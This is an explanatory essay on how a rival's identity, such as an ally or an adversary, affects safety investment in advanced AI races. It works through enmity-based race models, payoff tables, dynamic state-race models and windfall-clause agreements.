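# How a Rival's Identity Affects Safety Investment in Advanced AI Races

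## What rival identity means and how its effect could be measured

An AI race is a competition in which being first to build or deploy advanced AI brings a large advantage. The competitors, which may be states or companies, must each divide their effort between speed and safety. Rival identity means who the competitor is, as distinct from how capable it is or how far ahead or behind it is. For example, a government that learns a foreign laboratory is six months behind its own might spend less on AI safety if that laboratory belonged to an adversary than if an equally capable one belonged to an ally. A company's safety spending might likewise depend on whether its competitor is a domestic firm it knows well or a foreign one it hardly knows.

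Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time that a competitor devotes to lowering the chance that its system causes harm. It includes the delay when a company holds back a finished model for testing. In his chapter of the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage writes that outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks with a new model in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to more mature safety processes and partly to tighter competition.

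A rival can affect safety in this way only if there is a safety-performance tradeoff, meaning that making a system safer delays it or makes it less capable, and vice versa. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents an economic model of one such tradeoff. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and computing power used for one is unavailable for the others. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Halving the capability share lengthens the last phase of development from 18 months to about 22. That phase begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. These figures are the assumptions and results of a scenario. The tradeoff in it is less than one for one because Gan assumes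 that half of the baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power.

In late 2026, the frontier is largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of companies in China build competitive models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

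### Five routes from identity to safety

An adversary differs from an ally in several respects at once, and each could change safety spending by itself.

A rival's identity affects, among other things, how bad it would be to lose to that rival. A government that comes second to an ally may lose markets, while one that comes second to an adversary may fear coercion. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman included this in a 2016 model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates for companies. Each competitor chooses a level of safety and can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, but it may still prefer a rival's safe win to a disaster. This preference is expressed as a number called enmity, which ranges from 0, if the competitor is indifferent to a rival's safe win, to 1, if it considers that win as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much losing would matter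 to a competitor, whereas race position (whether it is ahead, level or behind, and by how much) affects how likely it is to lose.

Expecting a rival to be careless can either weaken or strengthen a company's reasons to be careful. If a disaster would harm every competitor (a shared risk) and a careless rival will probably cause one anyway, restraint does little to prevent it, and there is even a safety argument for getting there first. But if carelessness risks only a setback for the careless company itself (a private risk), a patient competitor can wait for that setback. Companies have already written expectations of this kind into policy. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right to relax safeguards if other developers did so. A careless rival can be either ahead or behind in the race.

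Rivals also differ in how well outsiders can observe their progress. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because the important advances are in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. A government that cannot see them may assume the worst. Kreps adds that democracies may find value in publishing test results, while authoritarian states may resist exposure. If so, visibility depends partly on who the rival is. Currently, however, American laboratories mostly keep their models proprietary, as Gul notes, while China is a major force in open-weight AI, models whose parameters anyone can download. A released Chinese model is therefore often easier to inspect than an American one, though neither release reveals what its maker is still training. Visibility is distinct from race position, because a rival that is six months behind could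 appear level, or a year behind, to someone who cannot see its work.

Competitors also differ in whether anyone can enforce a promise between them. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan observes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Still, one government has authority over all six signatories and could attach penalties later. An American and a Chinese developer would have no such common authority even if their models were equally capable.

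The remaining way a rival's identity can matter is through feelings such as pride, resentment, or the wish to beat that competitor in particular. Suppose two rivals are equally careful and equally visible, their promises are equally enforceable, and a victory by either would have the same practical consequences. If a decision-maker still spends less on safety against one of them, feeling is the likely reason. Such feelings are hard to distinguish from the harm of losing, because humiliation is part of that harm, and a mathematical model would probably combine both into one number. An experiment can separate them by holding the practical stakes fixed.

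Race position needs to be treated separately from identity because it can change behaviour on its own. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to their own place in the race, and those who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If an adversary happened to be ahead, corner-cutting in response to its lead could therefore be mistaken for an effect of its identity. Position also changes quickly, even when a rival's identity stays the same. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

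### Restraint as a game

Game theory helps show where these routes affect a decision. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it may be bad for every competitor.

Suppose two equally capable companies share a market worth 12 each round in proportion to their speed. The payoffs are based on those in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), with numbers chosen for illustration. An unsafe company is twice as fast as a safe one, and a safe company pays 1 for its precautions. Two safe companies therefore earn 5 each, and two unsafe companies earn 6 each. If only one is safe, it earns 3 and the unsafe one earns 8. If an unsafe company also faces a private risk, a 25 percent chance of a setback that wipes out its own earnings for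 the round, its average earnings fall from 8 to 6 against a safe rival and from 6 to 4.5 against an unsafe one. Each cell below gives the company's payoff first and the rival's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Company is unsafe | 6, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 |

The company earns more by being unsafe whether the rival is safe (6 instead of 5) or unsafe (4.5 instead of 3). The rival faces the same choice, so both end up unsafe and earn 4.5 each, although each would earn 5 if both were safe. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve the problem, because the company earns more by cutting corners even when the rival is certain to be careful. An enforceable promise to be safe can solve it. For example, a fine of 2 for unsafe work would reduce the 6 to 4 and the 4.5 to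 2.5, so each company would earn more by being safe whatever the other did. But the fine can be enforced only if someone detects the unsafe work.

If the chance of a setback rises from 25 to 40 percent and nothing else changes, the companies face a different game.

| Stag hunt | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 5, 5 | 3, 4.8 |
| Company is unsafe | 4.8, 3 | 3.6, 3.6 |

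This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, one with both companies safe and one with both unsafe. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these payoffs, a company does better by choosing safety only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to be safe. A company that thinks an ally is 90 percent likely to be safe and an adversary 50 percent likely would choose safety against the ally and race against the adversary, even with the same capability, gap and stakes.

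Hostility can also do harm here. Suppose one company counts each point its rival earns as a loss of a fifth of a point to itself. Against a safe rival, being safe is now worth 4 to that company and being unsafe is worth 4.2, so it cuts corners even if it trusts the rival completely. The rival expects this and does best to cut corners too. Fairly mild hostility on one side has therefore removed the safe equilibrium. This result is sensitive to the chance of a setback, though. If that chance were 45 percent, the same hostility would not remove the equilibrium.

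Real races last longer than one round, which can change the incentives. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses an experimental game in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The unsafe choice also pays more in every round, so a player who considers only the current round will always choose it. But each company risks losing everything at the end, and that risk rises with the number of unsafe choices it made, so a player who considers the whole race may choose safety.

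Rivals can also show restraint without a contract or any goodwill between them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed from moment to moment under a shared risk of disaster. The risk appears once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions catch up. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are only modestly above the threshold and race if they are far above it.

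### The ideal test

The cleanest test would hold capability, gap and stakes fixed, change only the rival's name, and measure safety investment. An experimenter might recruit several hundred officials or executives who make such decisions and give them the same briefing: a rival is four months behind, it has a stated number of chips, and the winner gains a stated advantage. Each participant would divide 100 units of computing power between capability and safety, and decide how many weeks to hold the finished system for testing. If the participants were American, a random half might read that the rival is Britain and the other half that it is China. The difference between the two groups' averages would be the effect of the name.

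That result is harder to interpret because the rival's name conveys information. Participants who see "China" in the briefing may infer that the rival is secretive or that its promises can't be enforced, even if the text mentions neither. This version of the test would therefore measure the combined effect of all five routes. To isolate the effect of feelings about the rival, the briefing would also have to specify what the rival would do if it won, how careful it is, what inspectors can see and what happens to a side that breaks a promise. Participants would have to believe all of these details, which is difficult when they read about the rival country every day. Varying the details one at a time would show how much each contributes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI race experiment that changes only the rival's nationality and measures safety investment.

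Each kind of existing evidence falls short of this standard in a different way. Mathematical models can show what follows if identity changes a competitor's payoffs or beliefs, but they assume that change and cannot measure its size in real people. Laboratory experiments can assign rivals at random and record choices that have real consequences for the players, but the stakes are far below those of a national AI programme. Survey experiments, which randomly give respondents different wordings, can vary a country's name while keeping everything else the same, but they record opinions rather than spending. Wargames place players in a detailed crisis with named countries, but so much happens in each game, and organisers run so few of them, that it is hard to trace a decision to the rival's identity.

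Governments and companies make decisions involving real money and real rivals, but nobody assigned those rivals at random. An American laboratory's closest competitors are mostly American. Its Chinese competitors are some months behind, more often release their models openly, and work in a country with far fewer chips. About 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022 and 72 percent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the laboratory treats the two groups differently, nationality is only one possible reason.

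## A simple model in which hostility lowers safety

The simplest way to study hostility on its own is to add it to a game's payoffs and change nothing else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) does this with the enmity scale.

Each of n teams has a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, which is the same for every pair.

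Moving from no precautions to total safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. For example, if total safety takes an extra year of work, µ = 1 means that the most capable team possible is a year ahead of the least capable. When µ is close to 0, cutting corners largely decides who wins, and in equilibrium the teams take almost no precautions. When µ is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

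### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory can be in this position even if it knows exactly what staff and computing power it has, because it may not know how hard advanced AI is to build. Since the teams have the same information, they choose the same s in a symmetric equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n.

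Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. It now wins the races it would have lost by less than ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of µ, so those races make up a share ε/µ of the total, however many teams there are. Winning one of them instead of losing it raises the team's expected payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a difference of es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εes/µ.

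The cut also has a cost. In the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, which costs ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety in either direction when the gain equals the cost:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

A team gains by cutting safety if it is above this level and by adding safety if it is below. If µ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, so every team chooses total safety and the risk of disaster is 0. Otherwise, the risk is 1 − µ/(en).

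With two teams and µ = 1, enmity of 1 gives s = 0.5 and a 50 percent risk of disaster, while enmity of 0.5 gives s = 1 and no risk. Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so five teams with enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two teams with enmity of 1.

### When teams know more

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win, so it has a lot to lose from an unsafe system. A weak team seldom wins and gives up little by dropping its precautions. Safety therefore rises with capability. Balancing gain and cost as before gives the condition

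e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It matters because stronger teams also take more precautions, which brings the teams' scores closer together and allows a small cut to overtake more rivals. The solution is a straight line, s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

The overall risk is the average of 1 − s over the winner's possible capabilities. If µ is below 1 + e(n − 1), the risk equals 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(1 + e(n − 1))]. With two teams and µ = 1, this is 1 − 2/[3(1 + e)], or about 67 percent when enmity is 1 and 56 percent when it is 0.5.

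If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap Δ between it and the team in second place, the laggard. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake the leader, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose safety up to Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller, without giving the laggard a reason to overtake.

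For example, if total safety takes a year and the leader is six months ahead, Δ is 0.5. The leader can maintain total safety against a laggard whose enmity is 0.5 or less, but only half that level against a laggard whose enmity is 1. With two teams and µ = 1, the risk of disaster averaged over all possible gaps is e − e²/3. The table compares the three cases.

| Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
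|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes all the risk when teams have no information, but only a sixth of it when information is private. With no information, safety is inversely proportional to enmity, so every team's safety doubles from 0.5 to 1. With public information, the leader's safety also doubles, but only until it reaches 1. A leader that is far ahead was already fairly safe and has little left to gain, so average safety rises from 33 to 58 percent rather than doubling. With private information, the divisor 1 + e falls only from 2 to 1.5, so each team's safety rises by a third, and the weakest teams still have almost nothing to lose, however low enmity is.

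Under the private-information formula, the risk approaches one in three as enmity approaches 0, even though at exactly 0 both teams could choose total safety and neither would gain by changing. This happens because the highest score always wins. A very weak team drops its precautions, slightly stronger teams cut theirs to stay ahead of it, and so on up the scale. The scores end up so close together that even slight enmity makes a further cut worthwhile.

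*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule in a version of the model for two states. Here a higher score raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds. Safety then becomes total as enmity approaches 0, even with private information. The one-in-three risk therefore comes from assuming that the higher score always wins.

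Both papers find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. In the table, public information is at least as safe as private information at every level of enmity. But if µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is about 12 percent with public information and 5 percent with private information. A race with public information can be dangerous whenever the second team is close behind the leader, while a race with private information is dangerous only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when capabilities vary a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is high, because otherwise it mainly shows weak states that they are too far behind to catch up.

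They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The episode fits the claim that a mistaken belief about who is ahead can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because missile counts measure speed and do not show which precautions either country gave up.

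### Hostility and carelessness

A careless rival gives a team a reason to race even if the team feels no hostility towards it. If team i wins, it expects a payoff of sᵢ. If team j wins, team i expects (1 − e)sⱼ. To team i, winning instead of losing is therefore worth

sᵢ − (1 − e)sⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + esⱼ.

The term sᵢ − sⱼ is the safety lost when a less careful team wins, and it remains even if enmity is 0. The term esⱼ is the effect of hostility. It shrinks as the rival becomes more careless, because losing to a rival that is certain to cause a disaster is equally bad whether that rival is a friend or an enemy.

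To see how the two interact, suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and the rival's safety level is fixed. The other team then does best by choosing the following safety levels.

| | Rival's safety is 100% | Rival's safety is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity is 0.5 | 100% | 47% |
| Enmity is 1 | 82% | 40% |

Here the rival's carelessness affects the team's safety much more than whether the rival is a friend or an enemy. Doubling enmity lowers the team's safety by 18 points against a careful rival but by only 7 against a careless one. A government that distrusts an adversary's safety practices might therefore cut corners on safety almost as much when racing an equally careless ally.

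In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, all teams want the same things, and any difference in their safety comes from differences in capability. Later models of competing companies let them differ in caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who model states, similarly assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

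Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity (e) can be high because two states are already rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage over anyone. A race for a slightly better fighter jet has low enmity even between bitter rivals, since losing the race changes little. A high value of e can therefore reflect the size of the prize as much as the identity of the competitor.

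They illustrate the effect of a rival's identity with the atomic bomb. The United States accepted some risks in the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and they presume it would have accepted less risk if Britain had been the competitor. This is plausible, but it is a guess about something that never happened. Their notes also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who says the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. This counts against a simple version of the comparison, because fear of Germany cannot explain those later risks. Momentum or rivalry with the Soviet Union might explain them.

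### What changes if the assumptions change

Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity between teams as a possible refinement. With public information, the argument that gave s = Δ/e uses only the laggard's enmity, because the laggard decides whether to overtake. If an American laboratory had a known lead over a Chinese one, its safety in this model would depend on how much the Chinese laboratory minded an American victory.

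By the same reasoning, a leader with several laggards can be only as safe as the smallest ratio of gap to enmity allows. Suppose a domestic company is 0.2 behind with enmity of 0.2, and a foreign company is 0.5 behind with enmity of 1. The domestic company's ratio is 1, which would allow total safety, but the foreign company's ratio is 0.5. The foreign company limits the leader's safety despite being further behind, only because it is more hostile. If its enmity fell to 0.5, the leader could be totally safe with the same gaps.

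A team with enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win. Armstrong and colleagues set this case aside, but extending their no-information formula to an enmity of 2, with two teams and µ = 1, gives a disaster risk of 75 percent, compared with 50 percent at an enmity of 1. With public information, the extra hostility has no effect, because at an enmity of 1 the laggard is already willing to drop all its precautions to win. Real competitors this hostile would also have options that the model leaves out, such as sabotage.

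Each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can wait, respond to a rival's choice or punish a broken promise. In other models, the race unfolds over time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, for example, states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks.

The simple model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This doesn't fit well with a race in which companies trailing the leader also release powerful systems, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well. If both sides' precautions count equally, no one knows any capabilities, µ is 1 and the higher score always wins, their formula gives a 75 percent risk of disaster at enmity of 1 and 25 percent at enmity of 0.5. Halving enmity still reduces the risk a great deal, but no longer eliminates it. Each state takes fewer precautions than before because it receives only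 part of their benefit.

**The model assumes that more safety always means less speed.** In a preprint of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues called it restrictive to assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. A more basic objection is that some safety work doesn't slow a company down, and some even helps it compete. Rinehart (2026), in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. One example is Petri, an AI agent that puts other models through realistic conversations to find deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour.

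If a tool like this speeds up testing, a company has reason to use it whoever its rivals are. But it may add less to total safety than expected. Suppose every team can reach a safety level of 0.3 without slowing down. With two teams, µ = 1, enmity of 1 and no information, the equilibrium is still s = 0.5, because the benefit and harm of a small cut at that level are the same as before. The teams now give up speed for only 0.2 of safety instead of 0.5. The safety they get without slowing down raises the total only if it exceeds the level they would have chosen anyway, so it helps most in the most dangerous races. Rinehart's examples show that competition can produce safety tools, but not whether companies then spend less on slower precautions, such as months of testing.

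### Agreements that would make the race safer

In *AI races*, an unpublished article, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to race to very low levels of safety. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, this is because such a race leaves everyone with bad prospects, in which either a disaster happens or the other laboratory controls the AI. They would all do better under some other arrangement, for instance if they chose at random who drops out or enforced an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

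We can use Armstrong and colleagues' model to estimate how large the benefit might be. With two teams, µ = 1, enmity of 1 and no information, each team wins half the time with a system that works half the time, so its expected utility is 0.25. If the teams tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the remaining team could choose total safety, and each team's expected utility before the toss would be 0.5. If µ were 0.1, the expected utility of racing would fall to 0.025 while that of the coin toss stayed at 0.5, so both teams gain more from avoiding a race when the race is worse.

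Mutual hostility makes this bargain less valuable, but two evenly matched teams would both still prefer the coin toss to the race at any enmity below 2. In the extreme case where enmity reaches 2, a rival's safe win is as much worse than a disaster as one's own safe win is better, so the toss and the race are both worth nothing on average.

Keeping the agreement is the harder problem. At an enmity of 1, the team that loses the toss gets nothing by honouring the agreement and could do better by secretly starting again. Ord's argument is therefore strongest when someone can enforce the competitors' promises, so a rival's identity matters here even if hostility doesn't. Publishing safety research requires less trust, since a company can see whether its rival has published. But in this model it would work like free safety, which raises a very low level of safety and might do little for a moderate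 one.

A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, argues that people who are trying hard to build AI quickly may be mistaken about what serves them. Their behaviour shows that they think they are in a race, but it doesn't show that going faster is in their own interest. This is a fair objection to treating observed speed as proof that the payoffs reward it, although a race based on a mistake could be just as dangerous as a rational one.

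Companies could also change the payoffs directly. Under a windfall clause, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, AI developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the model. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, losing matters less, because a smaller share goes to the rival and the donations benefit everyone. Effective enmity becomes

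e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

where d is how bad a company considers the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two companies with enmity of 1 each pledge half the prize, and d is 0.25. Their effective enmity falls to 0.57. With µ = 1 and public information, the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 46 percent. With private information it falls only to 58 percent, for the same reason that friendlier feelings had a smaller effect there. The pledge can lower the risk even if the companies dislike each other as much as before, because it changes how much the losing company loses.

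Companies would also need a reason to sign. The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no company has to give away its winnings while a rival keeps its own. With two companies, µ = 2 and enmity of 0.5, even pledging the entire prize makes both better off if d is at most about 0.4. At enmity of 1, the limit rises to about 0.7. Hostile competitors have more reason to sign than friendly ones because their race is more dangerous and the clause improves safety more.

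They may not trust each other to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company that won the prize might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to hold it to its promise. The model also assumes that the prize can be divided like money. That is reasonable for two companies competing for profits, but a government that fears coercion by an adversary would still fear it if the adversary's leading company gave half its profits to charity.

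## Models of races between states over time

Governments can usually wait, learn more about a technology and deploy a safer version later, an option that the static model leaves out. Waiting is dangerous if a rival may deploy first, so how long a state can safely wait depends on who the rival is and how far along it is.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. The first state to deploy a new technology successfully gains the advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state either waits or deploys a version no more advanced than its knowledge allows, so a state at level 2 can deploy version 1 or 2. Deploying means building the system and trying to gain the advantage with it, for instance by threatening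 the rival with a swarm of autonomous drones.

A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. More advanced versions are more likely to win. The risk of disaster depends on how well the state understands what it deploys. The risk is highest for the most advanced version the state can build (the full risk) and lower for a version one level below that (the partial risk). A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its deployment can't fail or cause a disaster. If a period ends without a winner or a disaster, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and both choose again. If both deploy in the same period, the more advanced version takes effect first, and the order is random if the versions are equally advanced.

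The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. These are the static model's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so e measures enmity on the same scale as before. Stafford and his co-authors assume e is below 1, which means both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

They use the term low-tech performance for the chance that version 1 settles the race, whether by winning it or by causing a disaster. In one of their examples, the full risk is 11 percent and the partial risk is 1 percent. If low-tech performance is 14 percent, a single deployment has these odds:

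| Deployment | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, by a state at level 1 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Version 1, by a state at level 2 | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Version 2, by a state at level 2 | 14% | 11% | 75% |

The model can have several equilibria, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* focuses on the one with the lowest risk of disaster, which is a best case. When the temptation to cut corners is moderate, states may hold back only if each expects the other to. Two states that distrust each other could therefore end up in a more dangerous equilibrium.

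### When a laggard gambles

Suppose first that both states are at level 2. If both wait, each is equally likely to master the technology first, so each expects −e/2. A state that deploys version 1 has a 13 percent chance of winning, which improves its payoff by e/2, and a 1 percent chance of a disaster, which worsens it by 1 − e/2. Deploying is worthwhile if

0.13 × e/2 > 0.01 × (1 − e/2),

which simplifies to 0.14e > 0.02, or e above about 0.14. In general, level states take no risk as long as enmity multiplied by low-tech performance is at most twice the partial risk.

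Suppose one state is at level 1 and the other at level 2. The laggard can build only version 1, which it understands poorly. If it deploys, it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it waits, the leader will probably win and the laggard will get about −e. Deploying therefore raises the laggard's payoff by e in 3 percent of cases and lowers it by 1 − e in 11 percent. This is worthwhile if 0.03e > 0.11(1 − e), or e above about 0.79, which describes a laggard so hostile that it considers losing almost as bad as a disaster.

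The table shows the risk that the race eventually ends in disaster, calculated from the same numbers and a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level.

| Enmity | Both states at level 2 | One at level 2, one at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 0.16 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.16 to 0.79 | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Above 0.79 | 6.8% | 41% |

With enmity just above 0.14, tied states deploy version 1, but a leader still waits because it has a good chance of mastering the technology before the laggard catches up. Above 0.16, the leader deploys version 1 too, while the laggard holds back. From there to 0.79, a close race is only slightly riskier than one with a leader. Both kinds of race usually end with a state at level 2 deploying version 1, and about one in 14 of the deployments that end a race is a disaster. Once enmity passes 0.79, the laggard also takes the risk of deploying,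 and the risk of disaster jumps to 41 percent.

The general result has the same three ranges, which depend on the product of enmity and low-tech performance. There is no risk if this product is at most twice the partial risk. Above that, a close race is riskier than one with a laggard until the product reaches a threshold, τ, which is about 0.11 in this example. Beyond τ, the race with a laggard is riskier. Stafford and his co-authors prove this for cases in which the partial risk is low, the full risk is intermediate and learning is either very slow or very fast. Their numerical calculations suggest that, when enmity is high, a close race is at least as safe as one with a laggard under a wider range of conditions.

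Because the threshold applies to a product, a laggard is dangerous only when it is both hostile and still capable of winning. If version 1 had only a 1 percent chance of winning and the same 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, the laggard would hold back unless its enmity were above 0.9. A reckless laggard can also make the leader more reckless, since the leader may deploy sooner to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The lagging players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* behaved similarly to the laggard in this model.

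The static model seemed to point the other way, since with public information its most dangerous races were the close ones. The models differ in how much a state gains by cutting corners. In the static model, the slightest cut can turn a tie into certain victory. Here, a state at level 2 that switches from version 1 to version 2 raises its chance of winning from 13 to 14 percent and gets to go first, but it also raises the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. If version 2 were far more powerful, states at the same level would use it, and close races would be dangerous in this model too.

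Higher enmity never lowers the minimum risk of disaster in the cases that *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines. A state cuts corners because it minds losing, and minding more makes every gamble that might avoid a loss more attractive, without making any gamble less attractive. But higher enmity often has no effect. In the table, raising enmity from 0.2 to 0.7 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 multiplies the risk in a race with a laggard by six. The jumps are sharp partly because the states have few versions to choose from. Still, researchers who compared two moderately hostile rivals might find no difference between them and wrongly conclude that hostility is harmless.

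Stafford and his co-authors illustrate enmity with two countries watching the United States develop a new weapon. They think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed in order to catch up, but Russia might. With an enmity (e) of 0.1, Britain would wait even if it were level with the United States. With an enmity of 0.9, Russia would gamble when behind. The contrast makes the mechanism clear, but they offer no evidence for it. Britain also shares intelligence with the United States and could expect to benefit from an American weapon, and the model has only the single number e to represent all of that.

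The main results also hold in an extension where a disaster harms only the state that deploys. For example, more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War as the US military rushed new aircraft into service. In this extension, a state has no reason to deploy early just to forestall a rival's disaster, but it still wants to win. The main results hold with three states too, although an intermediate level of enmity can then make a race with two leaders and one laggard the safest kind.

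Because the model fixes a disaster at −1, doubling its severity while everything else stays the same is equivalent to halving enmity, so a worse potential disaster should also make these states more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the race to build artificial general intelligence. In its model, a larger shared catastrophe does not deter the competitors and widens the range of conditions in which they deploy despite expecting to lose by it.

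If a state's rival is about to deploy an equally risky system and the winner takes nearly everything, a disaster is as likely whether the state goes first or second, so the size of the potential disaster gives it no reason to wait. In the model of Stafford and his co-authors, if two evenly matched states both wait, each has an even chance of winning with a technology that has become safe. Restraint therefore depends on each state believing that the other will wait, which is easier to believe of some rivals than of others.

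### Safer technology and riskier choices

Risk compensation means taking more risk because each risky act has become safer. Drivers with seat belts may drive a little faster, which offsets some of the belts' benefit. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm.

In a technology race, risk compensation can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety advance and more. A second set of numbers in *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows how. Version 1 settles the race half the time and version 2 does so 95 percent of the time. The partial risk is 5 percent, and each state has a 25 percent chance per period of moving up a level. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Researchers then find ways to make each state's most advanced version safer, which lowers the full risk. The overall risk of disaster, calculated from these numbers, changes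 as follows:

| Full risk of one deployment | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

Cutting the full risk from 22 to 16 percent lowers the overall risk between the more hostile states from 24 to 17 percent, but raises it between the friendlier states from 4 to 17 percent.

When the full risk is 22 percent, the friendlier states both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only version 1. At 18 percent, they would both deploy version 2 if they were level, so the leader deploys version 1 at once to avoid that contest. At 16 percent, from the start, each state deploys the most advanced version it can build. The more hostile states were already doing this at 22 percent, so lowering the risk could not make them less cautious, and it made every deployment safer.

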